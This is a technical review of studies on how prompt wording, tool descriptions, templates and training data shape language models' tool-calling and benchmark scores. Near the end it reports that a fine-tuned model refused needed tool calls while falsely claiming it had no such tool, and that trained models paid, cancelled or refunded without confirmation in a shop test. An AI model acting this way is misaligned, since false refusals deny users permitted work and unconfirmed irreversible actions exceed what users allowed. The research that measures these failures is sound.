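| Wording | Order | Closing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question, then molecule | "Answer with the letter of the correct option only." |
| 2 | Molecule, then question | "Reply with a single letter." |
| 3 | Molecule, then question | "Respond with only the option letter." |
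| 4 | Question, then molecule | "The answer is one of A, B, C, D. Give the letter." |
| 5 | Question, then molecule | "Output just the letter of the best candidate." |

The models answered the same questions under several conditions. Without tools, they either answered at once or reasoned first. In the main tool condition, the text loop, a description of the tools came before the unchanged question. The model could write up to six calls in plain text, read the results and then answer. In the supplied-report condition, the prompt already contained the tool's result, so the model had nothing to call. In the empty-tools condition, every call returned "no information". In the forced-call condition, the program rejected the first answer the model gave without making a call. Three models also ran through their native interfaces.

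One test item was to count the non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule. With four of the five wordings, Qwen3-8B called the counting tool and answered correctly. With the fifth, it counted the atoms in prose, ran out of tokens before calling the tool, and answered incorrectly. When the prompt included the tool's result, it answered correctly with all five wordings.

### Wording spread and call frequency

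To measure how much a comparison depends on wording, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski take the accuracy of two models, $a$ and $b$, under each wording $w$. The pairwise wording spread is

$$S_{ab} = \max_{w} D_{ab}(w) - \min_{w} D_{ab}(w), \qquad D_{ab}(w) = \text{acc}_a(w) - \text{acc}_b(w)$$

If one model leads by the same margin under every wording, the spread is zero, even if the wording raises or lowers both scores.

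A second formula links a model's accuracy to its call frequency $c$, the share of episodes (attempts at a question) with at least one call:

$$\text{acc} = a_0 + c\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

Here $a_1$ is the accuracy in episodes with a call and $a_0$ is the accuracy in episodes without one. The formula is true by arithmetic, but it does not show that a call causes the difference in accuracy, because a model may make calls more often on easier or harder questions.

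Suppose a model is right in 98% of episodes where it calls a tool and 50% of those where it doesn't. If it calls the tool in 95% of episodes, its accuracy is 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956. If another wording lowers its call frequency to 60%, its accuracy falls to 0.788, although it uses the tool's results just as well as before. The spread in its accuracy between the two wordings is 0.168. Suppose a second model scores 0.88 under both wordings. The first model leads it by 0.076 under the first wording and trails it by 0.092 under the second, so the ranking reverses.

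### What happened to the comparisons

The real results for molecules closely resembled this example. The median spread was 0.17 with the text loop and 0.02 with supplied reports. When models made a call, they were right 97% to 100% of the time, so their accuracy depended almost entirely on how often they called. Differences in call frequency accounted for 94% of the variation in the gaps between models for molecules, 75% for graphs and 57% for music, but less than 10% for tables and mathematics.

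The table shows accuracy averaged over the wordings and over the different notations for each item.

| Model | Molecules: reasoning only | Molecules: text loop | Molecules: report supplied | Tables: reasoning only | Tables: text loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
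| Gemma-3-12B | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Phi-4 can read the tool's result as well as the other five models, but it called a tool in only half of its episodes. A leaderboard with tools would therefore make it seem by far the worst of the six on molecules.

The controls suggest that the spreads were small not only because the supplied report practically gives the model the answer, which could push every score near 100% and leave no room for a spread. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced about a quarter of the molecule and graph reports with wrong ones, accuracy fell by up to 0.26, but no spread was wider than when the models answered at once without tools. In music, the supplied reports raised accuracy only to about 0.59, and no spread widened there either.

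With tools, rewording the prompt reversed which model led in 4 of the 15 pairs in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics. A pair counted as reversed only if each model led by more than 0.05 under at least one wording. Without tools, no pair reversed in any domain. A developer who picked the best model under one wording would still lose only about 0.03 under the others in music and less than 0.01 elsewhere.

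These figures describe five particular wordings. When three of the models received five more wordings, the spreads in their molecule results with tools grew by a median factor of 2.9. The study also left out domains where wording initially had hardly any effect, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### What made the models call more steadily

For molecules, several changes to the text loop show what affects call frequency. Each cell gives the gap, in percentage points, between a model's highest and lowest call frequency across the five wordings, with its mean call frequency (%) in brackets. The last column counts the comparisons in which tools widened this gap, across three pairs of models in four chemical notations.

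| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B | Comparisons widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text loop | 43 (84) | 27 (50) | 22 (89) | 26 (90) | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the tokens | 41 (85) | 25 (53) | – | – | 4 of 4 |
| Half of the reports wrong | 42 (84) | 25 (49) | 23 (89) | – | 0 of 12 |
| Same closing sentence in every wording | 35 (83) | 21 (68) | 8 (95) | – | 7 of 12 |
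| Second tool description | 7 (97) | 6 (94) | 0 (100) | – | 0 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 (88) | 30 (64) | 11 (98) | – | 9 of 12 |
| Forced call | 1 (99) | 14 (77) | 21 (91) | – | 1 of 12 |
| Native interface | 0 (100) | – | 0 (100) | 0 (100) | 0 of 12 |

Wrong reports removed the widening without making the models call more steadily. This follows from the formula, because $a_1 - a_0$ shrinks when calls bring less benefit, so changes in $c$ matter less.

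The wording of the tool description mattered as much as the wording of the question. Earlier experiments showed that editing a description can redirect a model from one tool to another, but here it also determined whether the model called any tool. With the second description, all three models called the tool almost every time. When the description moved from the user's message to the system turn, Qwen3-8B called the tool under every wording in the molecule questions, but the gap between wordings for Llama-3.1-8B grew from 22 points to 52. A change that helps one model therefore may not help another.

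### When the prompt asks for the answer alone

In the domains with four options, the wording that asks for the answer alone lowered call frequencies most. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested separately. It called in at most 3% of episodes under that wording and in at least 61% under each of the others. When all five wordings ended with the same sentence, it called every time. On graph tasks, the same change reduced the gap between wordings for Llama-3.1-8B from 69 points to 9.

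A model that takes "Respond with only the option letter" literally should not call a function, because the instruction comes after the tool description and a function call is not an option letter. Strangely, "Reply with a single letter" asks for the same thing but did not suppress tool calls in Qwen2.5-72B. In an application, the rule about the answer should probably say when it applies, such as "Use the tools first if you need them. Your final answer must be a single letter." The study did not test this version.

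For Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, the closing sentence explained little of the gap. Without it, their gaps on molecules shrank by less than 10 points, and Qwen3-8B's gap on graphs grew from 10 points to 21. No wording was the worst for every model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ranked the wordings by call frequency for each model, the rankings barely agreed (Kendall's W was at most 0.13, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement).

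### Where the native interface helped

The native interface removed the sensitivity to wording for molecules, but not in every case. The table gives the gap in call frequency, in percentage points, first with the text loop and then with the native interface. The last column shows the number of comparisons in which the gap widened in each mode.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B | Comparisons widened |
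|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 43 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 26 → 0 | 10 → 0 of 12 |
| Graphs | 10 → 1 | 69 → 1 | 6 → 7 | 4 → 1 of 9 |
| Music | 34 → 10 | 48 → 1 | 24 → 23 | 6 → 0 of 9 |
| Tables | 36 → 1 | 45 → 0 | 29 → 63 | 6 → 4 of 9 |
| Mathematics | 9 → 60 | 6 → 0 | 10 → 12 | 0 → 2 of 3 |

Llama-3.1-8B's call rate became steady across wordings in every domain. On table questions, however, Mistral-Small-24B called a tool in 28% of episodes under one wording and 90% under another, and in mathematics Qwen3-8B's rate ranged from 24% to 84%. Both models can often answer these questions without a tool, so the wording may have more influence on whether they call one. Mistral's accuracy on table questions still rose from 0.46 to 0.63 with the native interface, despite its greater sensitivity to wording.

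In tables and mathematics, the text loop also caused problems largely unrelated to the decision to call a tool. Four models kept calling empty tools until they reached the call limit in 17% to 68% of table episodes. With the native interface, the share of table episodes in which Llama reached the limit fell from 61% to 8%.

Newer or larger models may behave differently. The Qwen3 models with at least 14 billion parameters called tools under almost every wording in the domains tested, although the 72B model from the previous generation had the widest gap between wordings. Qwen3-8B called a tool in 12% of molecule episodes with its thinking mode on and 84% with it off, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length by default.

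### Which part of the prompt prompts the call

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that differ by a single verb. When Qwen3-8B has a coding tool, it tends to call the tool if asked to "write" a function and to reply in text if asked to "discuss" the function. The two verbs describe different tasks, so this is not strictly a rewording. The researchers kept only the prompt pairs in which the verb changed the model's decision, so the pairs don't show how often a verb has this effect.

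A test with parts of the prompt removed is more useful for prompt design. The table gives the average probability, over 200 coding tasks, that the reply opens with Qwen3's marker for a function call.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role instruction, tool schema and output-format rule | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No output-format rule | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
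| No tool schema | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Output-format rule only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

When the prompt gave only a rule on how to write a call, the model called the tool almost regardless of the request. The schema made its calls depend on what the user wanted. Without the format rule, recorded calls nearly disappeared, but the measure recognises only one marker and would miss calls written in another form. This fits the suspicion of Liu, Lin and colleagues that attention to the output-format rule encourages needless calls. A prompt that describes the call format at length but the tool only briefly may therefore produce too many calls.

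Gong and colleagues also found a direction in the model's internal activations that controls whether it calls a tool. Subtracting it removed 93% of calls on requests with no command verb, such as "Is it true that ...?". They found similar directions in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, so many different phrasings could affect calling through the same internal state. Asking a model whether it needs a tool does not avoid this sensitivity to wording. *To Call or Not to Call* reports that small changes in the prompt also alter the model's answer to that question.

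### Rewording for commercial models

Tests on closed models are broader but less specific about the cause. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 research tasks from GAIA, and had GPT-4o write five variations of each. Their measure is accuracy on the variations divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

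The models handled failing tools and renamed data fields well, but some handled reworded tasks considerably better than others. The latest models were modestly better. The reworded tasks contain typos and abbreviations, as if written by hurried users, so they test more than rewording. Some also differ in difficulty from the original. For example, one variation replaces "the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands" with "Paris" in a question about the city's population.

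*AgentRobustBench* (2026) used a stricter procedure, in which GPT-5 mini paraphrased requests without changing any name, number or date. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, these paraphrases were among the changes that affected the benchmark's agents least. This does not contradict their own results, because one model's average can stay steady while its lead over another model changes.

### Seeds, history and system prompts on BFCL

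A benchmark run also involves choices that don't appear in the question, such as the random seed. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of several such choices on BFCL in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They first ran five Qwen and Llama models with ten random seeds each. Single-turn scores barely changed, but multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3 points, because an early difference can change the rest of a conversation.

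The next experiment varied how the model receives the earlier part of a conversation. In the native form, the chat template gives every message, call and result its own turn. In the flattened form, which some research projects use, the whole history goes into a single user message. Both forms contain the same information, but three Qwen models scored 6 to 8 points higher on multi-turn items with the native form. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history, instead of deleting it after each turn, added another 2 to 5 points for models that reason.

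The system prompt had the largest effect. With BFCL's default prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 22.7% on multi-turn items. With a prompt that Liu, Qian and colleagues edited by hand, it scored 37.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 38.9% with native function calling. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct function calls, it scored 39.4%. A paper that compared the trained model with the original on the default prompt would report a gain of 16.7 points, although the edited prompt alone gives 14.5.

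The edited prompt adds four notes. The first tells the model to write a short summary and stop once a call has completed the request, and to ask for any missing parameter. The second tells it to check each tool's description and parameter types. The other two cover multi-step requests and error recovery. Repeating the default prompt to make it longer had almost no effect (23.6%, compared with 22.9% in the same series of runs). The first two notes gave 36.0% and all four gave 37.5%, a difference that could easily be due to the random seed.

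Liu, Qian and colleagues conclude that the added instructions caused the gain. But the edited prompt also drops the rule that the reply may contain only function calls, and it replaces BFCL's Python-style calls with tagged JSON, which resembles Qwen3's own format. Their controls rule out length as the cause but do not separate the effect of these two changes from that of the added instructions. Dropping the calls-only rule could matter a lot, because a model that may write only calls has no proper way to say that it has finished. The default prompt may also be one reason GPT-5 nano did so badly on these conversations in the prompted runs by Sassella and colleagues.

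### Telling the model how to reason

Another kind of added instruction tells the model how to think before it calls a function. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* compared three versions of a prompt. The first asked only for the call, the second told the model to think step by step, and the third prescribed seven steps: identify the functions that fit, select from them, read their documentation, consider the parameters, extract and convert the values, draft the call, and check it. The table gives scores in per cent, weighted by the number of items, on version 2 of BFCL and on Nexus, another function-calling benchmark.

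| Model | BFCL: no reasoning | BFCL: free reasoning | BFCL: seven steps | Nexus: no reasoning | Nexus: free reasoning | Nexus: seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, native | 73.8 | 77.4 | 79.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.4 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 47.8 | 47.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70.9 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 38.0 |

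The seven steps gave the best score in every row, beating free reasoning by 1 to 6 points. GPT-4o wrote only the call in its native mode but still gained 5 points, so the instructions can help even when the model doesn't write out the steps.

On BFCL, most of the improvement came on the group of items that tests whether any tool is relevant. The seven steps raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on that group from 40.4% to 55.4%, but slightly lowered its scores on both groups that need a correct call, from 86.4% to 85.0% and from 66.4% to 65.1%. Native GPT-4o's score on the relevance group rose from 67.3% to 84.8%, and free reasoning helped it just as much. The seven steps never mention that no function may fit, but perhaps reading the documentation more carefully was enough for the models to notice.

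Some models did worse with reasoning. Mistral-7B fell from 60.7% without reasoning to 51.1% with free reasoning and 48.8% with the seven steps, partly because it had trouble with the format. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 76.2% to 68.1% with free reasoning and 74.4% with the seven steps. The researchers suspect that Qwen's developers had trained it heavily to write calls directly.

### What a fair comparison needs

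Researchers comparing two models first have to decide what "the same prompt" means. Identical text may resemble one model's training format more than the other's, which may explain why Claude-4-Sonnet lost most of its score in the benchmark runs without its native format. Testing each model through its own native interface is closer to what a customer would get, but the prompts then differ. Both tests are legitimate, and researchers should state which one they used.

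Within either test, the questions, tools, limits on calls and tokens, system prompt, treatment of earlier turns and method of reading answers should stay the same. The method of reading answers can by itself make results sensitive to wording. On the graph questions, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski first took the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply. When they instead read the letter after the word "ANSWER:", the median spread without tools fell from 0.25 to 0.05.

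Evaluators should vary both the wording and the random seed. They should test every model on every wording to see whether one model's lead holds across wordings. Each wording also needs repeated runs, because Rabanser and colleagues found that models often solved a task on one run and failed it on another, even at a temperature of zero, which should make output as repeatable as possible.

Results should report how often the model calls a tool as well as its accuracy, preferably for each question. On graph questions, Mistral-Small-24B's overall call frequency varied by only 6 percentage points across the wordings, but it called a tool under some wordings and not others on 38% of the questions.

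Running the test with the tool's result already in the prompt helps explain any remaining gap between the models. For the Boston question, the prompt would state that it is 15 degrees and raining. If both models then answer correctly under every wording, but one fails when it has to call the weather tool itself, its problem is getting the result. A developer could try a different tool description or the native interface before choosing another model.

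## Training experiments that vary the template

A prompt test can show that a model does worse with one format than another, but not why. The format may be harder to use, or the model's developers may have trained it on a different one. Claude-4-Sonnet scored much lower when Lei and colleagues moved its tools out of the native interface, but a model trained on their prompt format might have done well with it.

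Training experiments can help separate these explanations. Researchers train copies of one model on the same examples in different formats, then test each copy with the format it learned. If one copy still does better, its format is probably easier to use. These experiments never separate the explanations completely, because any model has read a great deal of JSON and code before the experiment begins.

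### The tool list in its own turn or in the system turn

Chen and colleagues at the chip company MediaTek ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. They trained copies of Breeze-7B, a model based on Mistral-7B, on 110,000 function-calling examples and 110,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. One copy was trained with the tool schemas in a separate turn under the role name "tools", and another with the schemas in the system turn, together with instructions for using them.

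The two copies wrote calls about equally well, scoring 85.25% and 85.94% on BFCL. In irrelevance detection, the copy with a separate turn scored 49.58% (119 of BFCL's 240 items), while the other scored 39.58% (95 items).

Chen and colleagues suggest that a separate turn makes prompts with tools look very different from prompts without them, so the model learns more easily when to call. But the irrelevance items also come with tools, so the presence of a separate turn cannot signal that the model should decline. The wording may have mattered more, because the system turn described the model as an expert in composing functions, while the other prompt described it only as a helpful assistant. The advantage of a separate turn also did not hold in both languages. On a Traditional Chinese version of the benchmark, the system turn scored 47.08% and the separate turn 36.67%.

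The researchers then tried to make the model decide whether to call a function before writing anything else. They added two special tokens to its vocabulary, one to open an ordinary answer and one to open a function call. The model starts every reply by choosing one of these decision tokens.

The tokens also made it easy to produce training examples in which the model should not call a function. If an example offers functions A, B and C, and the right response is to call A, the researchers can delete A from the list so that the model should not call anything. Normally someone would have to write a reply to replace the call, but here the model only has to learn to output the answer token. The table gives scores in per cent for the original training, for training with the token added, and for training with both the token and about 1,000 such examples.

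| Measure and place of the tool list | Original training | Token added | Token and no-call examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls, separate turn | 85.25 | 85.25 | 84.81 |
| Correct calls, system turn | 85.94 | 84.63 | 83.44 |
| Irrelevance detection, separate turn | 49.58 | 37.50 | 57.50 |
| Irrelevance detection, system turn | 39.58 | 47.50 | 65.42 |

The token alone lowered irrelevance detection by 12 points when the tool list had a separate turn and raised it by 8 points when the list was in the system turn, which put the system turn ahead. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, and with 240 items some of it may be chance. Adding no-call examples to the token training raised irrelevance detection by 18 to 20 points in both layouts and lowered call accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The better place for the tool list therefore depended on the rest of the training. Chen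 and colleagues didn't train a copy on no-call examples without the token, so it is unclear from the table whether the token was necessary.

The ordinary instruction-following examples affected results as much as the layout did. Without them, call accuracy fell by about 11 points and irrelevance detection by 11 to 13 points in both layouts. Leaving them out also halved the training data, which may explain part of the drop.

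### Whether training makes a format familiar

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports a case in which training did not close the gap between two formats, which suggests that they differed in more than their familiarity to the model. The researchers trained a coding agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. One version edited files with ordinary shell commands, and another used a single tool named `apply_patch`, modelled on the one in OpenAI's Codex. Both started from the same model and trained on the same tasks.

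The version with the patch tool averaged 48.6% on the test tasks, compared with 54.4% for the version with shell commands. After training, the parser still rejected 11.7% of the patch version's responses. With shell commands, it rejected 0.61% of responses over all of training and only one in the last quarter. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* attributes the gap to the model's unfamiliarity with the patch tool. A patch may also be harder to write than a shell command because it has a strict syntax of its own.

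Fine-tuning a model to reason before a call worked better than only prompting it to. Qwen2.5-14B scored lower on BFCL when prompted to reason than when it wrote only the call. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* also fine-tuned the model on examples with structured reasoning before the call. The fine-tuned model scored 79.8% on BFCL, compared with 76.2% for the model that called directly without this fine-tuning. On Nexus, it scored 37.1%, compared with 35.7% for a copy trained to call directly and 35.9% for one trained on free reasoning. The gains are small, but they suggest that the model did worse when prompted to reason because of its training, not because of the reasoning itself.

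Some small models cannot produce a format until they have trained on it. In *Small Models, Big Tasks*, Phi-3-mini never wrote parseable JSON, even with examples in the prompt, but did so 99.6% of the time after fine-tuning. A small Deepseek-Coder model went from 7.3% to 89.4% with examples in the prompt and to 99.4% with fine-tuning. Phi-2, Starcoder and Stable-code stayed at zero even after fine-tuning. A score of exactly zero suggests that these models made the same mistake every time, and a more tolerant parser might have recovered some calls.

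In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych measured how much of a fine-tuning gain comes from the format. They tested Phi-4-mini, which has a native call format but rarely uses it. BFCL's parser found no calls in its answers, so the model scored zero on every group of items that requires a call. Most of the answers were prose, typically with the call written as Python code. With a parser that also accepted such code, untagged JSON and doubled tags, the model scored 24.7% on the expert-written items. After fine-tuning, it scored 74.5% with the official parser, so about a third of the gain came from format alone. The rest came from calling more often and from making several calls when the request needed them. The very low native scores that Taheri and colleagues reported for Phi-4 Mini may have the same cause.

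Once a model writes the format reliably, enforcing stricter syntax helps little. *HobbyLM* (2026) used constrained decoding on a family of very small models to allow only real tool and argument names. Invented parameters fell from 3.8% to zero, but the share of fully correct calls did not change. The remaining errors were calls to real but wrong tools and mismatched values, such as "us" where the reference had "US". Cleaner training data helped more than constrained decoding did.

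### Training on many formats at once

Model makers can also train on so many formats that none is unfamiliar. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training data with nine combinations of formats. Tool definitions were in JSON, XML or Markdown, and calls were in JSON, XML or a version of XML that marks types. XML and Markdown each accounted for 40% of the definitions, and XML for half of the calls. The aim was for the models to learn what a tool definition means instead of memorising one syntax.

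For everyday use, the developers chose Markdown definitions because they took about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON, while XML took 15.2% fewer. Markdown saved up to about 48% for some small tools, where punctuation makes up much of the JSON, but only about 7% for tools of more than 1,000 tokens. These token counts don't measure accuracy, and the developers report BFCL accuracy as a single figure across six of the combinations, so the results don't show which combination worked best.

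That figure comes from a bug fix. JSON schemas can define a group of fields once and refer to it elsewhere. Early versions of the software that wrote the shorter formats copied the reference but left out the fields. In a tool for booking flights, the model could see that it had to supply a passenger, but not which details the passenger record needed. An invented schema with the same fault looks like this:

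```
JSON
"passenger": {"$ref": "#/$defs/Passenger"}
"$defs": {"Passenger": {"properties": {
    "name": {"type": "string"},
    "dob":  {"type": "string"}}}}

MARKDOWN, WITH THE FAULT
- passenger (Passenger, required)

MARKDOWN, REPAIRED
- passenger (object, required)
    - name (string)
    - dob (string)
```

The Markdown version of the tool definition left out fields that the full JSON definition contains, so the model sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, and the call failed. In one evaluation, fixing this bug raised single-turn accuracy on BFCL from 74.65% to 76.98%. A researcher who compared the two formats without noticing the bug could have concluded that models understand JSON better than Markdown.

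In their data for search and general tool use, the developers also randomised tool names, the names and order of parameters, descriptions, the layout of results and the way to submit the final answer. When they evaluated their largest model near the end of training, it still had weaknesses, including with unfamiliar harness formats, and they added a final round of fine-tuning to address these weaknesses.

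Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence for mixing formats. Alibaba varied the number of chat templates in training while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. With more templates, the model solved more tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Alibaba also tested whether ten models could follow the call formats of five coding tools. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent.

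| Model | Worst of five formats | Best of five formats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0 | 98.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 70.0 | 91.8 | 79.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 48.0 | 93.8 | 77.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 24.0 | 100.0 | 75.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 57.4 | 100.0 | 71.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
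| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 84.0 | 49.3 |

GLM-4.7 followed one format perfectly and another not at all, although both came with instructions in the prompt. Qwen3-Coder-Next was much more consistent across formats, but it may have had an advantage because its developers used their own benchmarks to guide its training.

Their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, don't clearly favor XML or JSON, which suggests that neither format is much easier for models in general. Six models ran in both an XML and a JSON version of the same harness. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next did better with JSON, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 did better with XML, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same with both. Kimi scored 10.6 points higher with JSON than with XML, and GLM scored 7.8 points lower.

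XML may still have an advantage for long pieces of code. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers added an XML-style call format because JSON requires a model to escape quotation marks and line breaks. This kind of escaping ruined GPT-4.1's scripts in the experiments by Patel and colleagues.

*ACLArena* (2026) takes the opposite approach and converts all its training data to Qwen3's template. It argues that learning several syntaxes for the same operation fragments the training signal and reduces transfer between tasks. Training on a single format is simpler for a company that controls the harness, but a model that other developers will use in their own software needs to handle formats its makers did not choose.

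### Hiding the names of tools

A model can also become too attached to the names in its training data. If it has seen a `timeout` parameter that takes a number of seconds, it may write a number even when a new tool's description asks for text such as "10s". To prevent this, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, replaced function and parameter names with random strings during training, a method they call function masking. They changed the names in the correct answer to match. Applied to the weather tool, it would look like this:

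```
ORIGINAL
Tool:    get_current_weather(location)
         "Reports present conditions in one city."
         location: "Town and state, such as Denver, CO"
Answer:  get_current_weather(location="Boston, MA")

MASKED
Tool:    vT3kq(zz81)
         "Reports present conditions in one city."
         zz81: "Town and state, such as Denver, CO"
Answer:  vT3kq(zz81="Boston, MA")
```

When function and parameter names are masked, the model can find the right ones only by reading their descriptions. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names in the Seal-Tools benchmark with random ones, the score of an earlier model, xLAM-1B, fell sharply, while their own model's score fell much less.

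In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen2 model on Seal-Tools with different shares of masked examples. With more masking, the model learned more slowly on Seal-Tools but did better on another benchmark, API-Bank. A developer whose application will always use the same ten tools may therefore do better without masking.

The main results do not isolate the effect of masking. Two models built on Deepseek-Coder and trained mainly on the same public dataset averaged 67.7 and 74.9 over five benchmarks on a combined measure of correct functions and arguments. The better one was trained with masked names, but also with 7,500 added examples of declining. *ToolPRM* (2025) tested masking separately, in a model that scores partly written calls so that another model can choose the best one. Masking raised the average on four groups of BFCL items from 84.9% to 85.6%, which could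 easily be chance. The benefit should be larger on tools whose names look less like those in the training data.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to use 12 tools for looking up places, distances and ticket prices, then changed different parts of the interface. One copy learned by imitating correct transcripts (supervised fine-tuning) and the other by reinforcement learning. Renaming the key that introduces a call's arguments, for example from `arguments` to `parameters`, did little harm to either copy. Replacing the tool names with identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D` caused many more errors, especially in the copy that learned by imitation.

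In a harder test, a tool kept its familiar name but its new description forbade using it. The untrained model's accuracy fell by 29.8 points, while the accuracy of the copy trained by imitation fell by 50.4, so the training had made the model less responsive to the description. When Lv and colleagues reworded tool names and descriptions in part of the training data, the loss was 14.9 points. Adding examples of failing tools and changed instructions reduced the loss to 4.1 points.

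*AdaReasoner* (2026) also reports that randomised tool training transferred well for an agent that works with images. After the agent trained on jigsaw puzzles, its score on a task it had not trained on rose from 28.1 to 78.9. Training without the randomisation did not improve its performance on new tasks.

Sets of tools differ in more than names and syntax. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) tests models trained on one public dataset against others. Models trained on Glaive, which consists largely of single calls, scored 64.8% on the xLAM dataset, below the 73.7% average for untrained models. Models trained on a mixture of datasets scored 82.5%. The datasets differ in content as well as format, so the Glaive models' lower score may have little to do with the template.

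*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B was tested on new subject areas in two kinds of task, it kept 43% and 67% of its gain from supervised fine-tuning, and 65% and 71% of its gain from reinforcement learning. The researchers also made 48 training runs for an airline assistant, some of which varied the interface. No interface choice had a significant effect after they corrected for the number of comparisons, but multi-turn training data lowered success on new airline tasks by 14.5 points.

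### How models learn to call too little or too much

Training data also affects whether a model calls a tool at all. The early data for K2-Horizon included calls to tools the prompt had not declared and calls whose tool names did not match the declared ones. Models trained on it often invented tool calls. The developers now check every example with a program that rejects these errors and stray markers from other models' templates.

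Kovalenko and Redchych had the opposite problem, in that their trained model often failed to call a tool when it should have. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 of their own examples and 15,000 from public datasets, aiming to teach it to use office tools efficiently and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The trained model succeeded on 99.4% of new tasks of the kind it had trained on. On BFCL, however, its accuracy on the expert-written items that need a call fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It answered 374 of 400 simple Python items without a call, and 255 of these answers contained the false claim that it did not have the tool it had been given.

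The model had learned this from the public data. About 780 examples contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and around 16% of all examples began with a reply that contained no tool call. The developers' own test did not detect the problem because its tasks either clearly needed a tool or were clearly off-topic.

Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 public examples with refusal phrases and limited how many other examples opened without a tool call. The model started calling tools again, but the training data now had fewer examples from which it could learn to decline. For instance, when asked for an external rate of return, it called a tool that computes an internal rate of return. They tried two remedies. One added tasks in which the needed tool was missing from the list. The other added tasks in which the available tools were on the right topic but could not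 do the job.

To make the near misses, the researchers took public requests that needed a call and replaced the tools with one to three others on a similar topic. The untrained model answered each request, and the researchers kept only the cases in which it declined, using its answers as the training examples. The table gives the results for each version of the training data. The last column shows how often the model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation in 547 tasks for an online shop, a setting that was not in its training data.

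| Training data | Expert-written calls (%) | User-contributed calls (%) | Irrelevance detection (%) | Unconfirmed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 76.2 | 88.8 | 7 |
| With public refusals | 31.4 | 58.2 | 95.8 | 37 |
| Refusals removed | 84.8 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 24 |
| Refusals removed, missing tools added | 87.0 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 42 |
| Refusals removed, near misses added | 86.7 | 77.9 | 89.6 | 64 |

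The examples with missing tools did not improve irrelevance detection, although Chen and colleagues had improved it by deleting the correct tool from their examples. Their models started with much lower scores, below 50%, and the tools left in their examples may have been closer to the request. BFCL's irrelevance items usually include a plausible tool, and only the near-miss examples prepared the model for that.

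The same data affected smaller models more. Training without the refusals cut Qwen3-1.7B's irrelevance detection from 81.2% to 35.4%. Falcon3-3B averaged 0.01 calls per task in the online shop after training with the missing-tool examples, compared with 6.2 after the same training without them. *HobbyLM* also found that a 500-million-parameter model became somewhat worse at declining when it learned to call tools more reliably. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance when about 10% of its training examples were refusals, though they caution that the right share depends on the model and the data.

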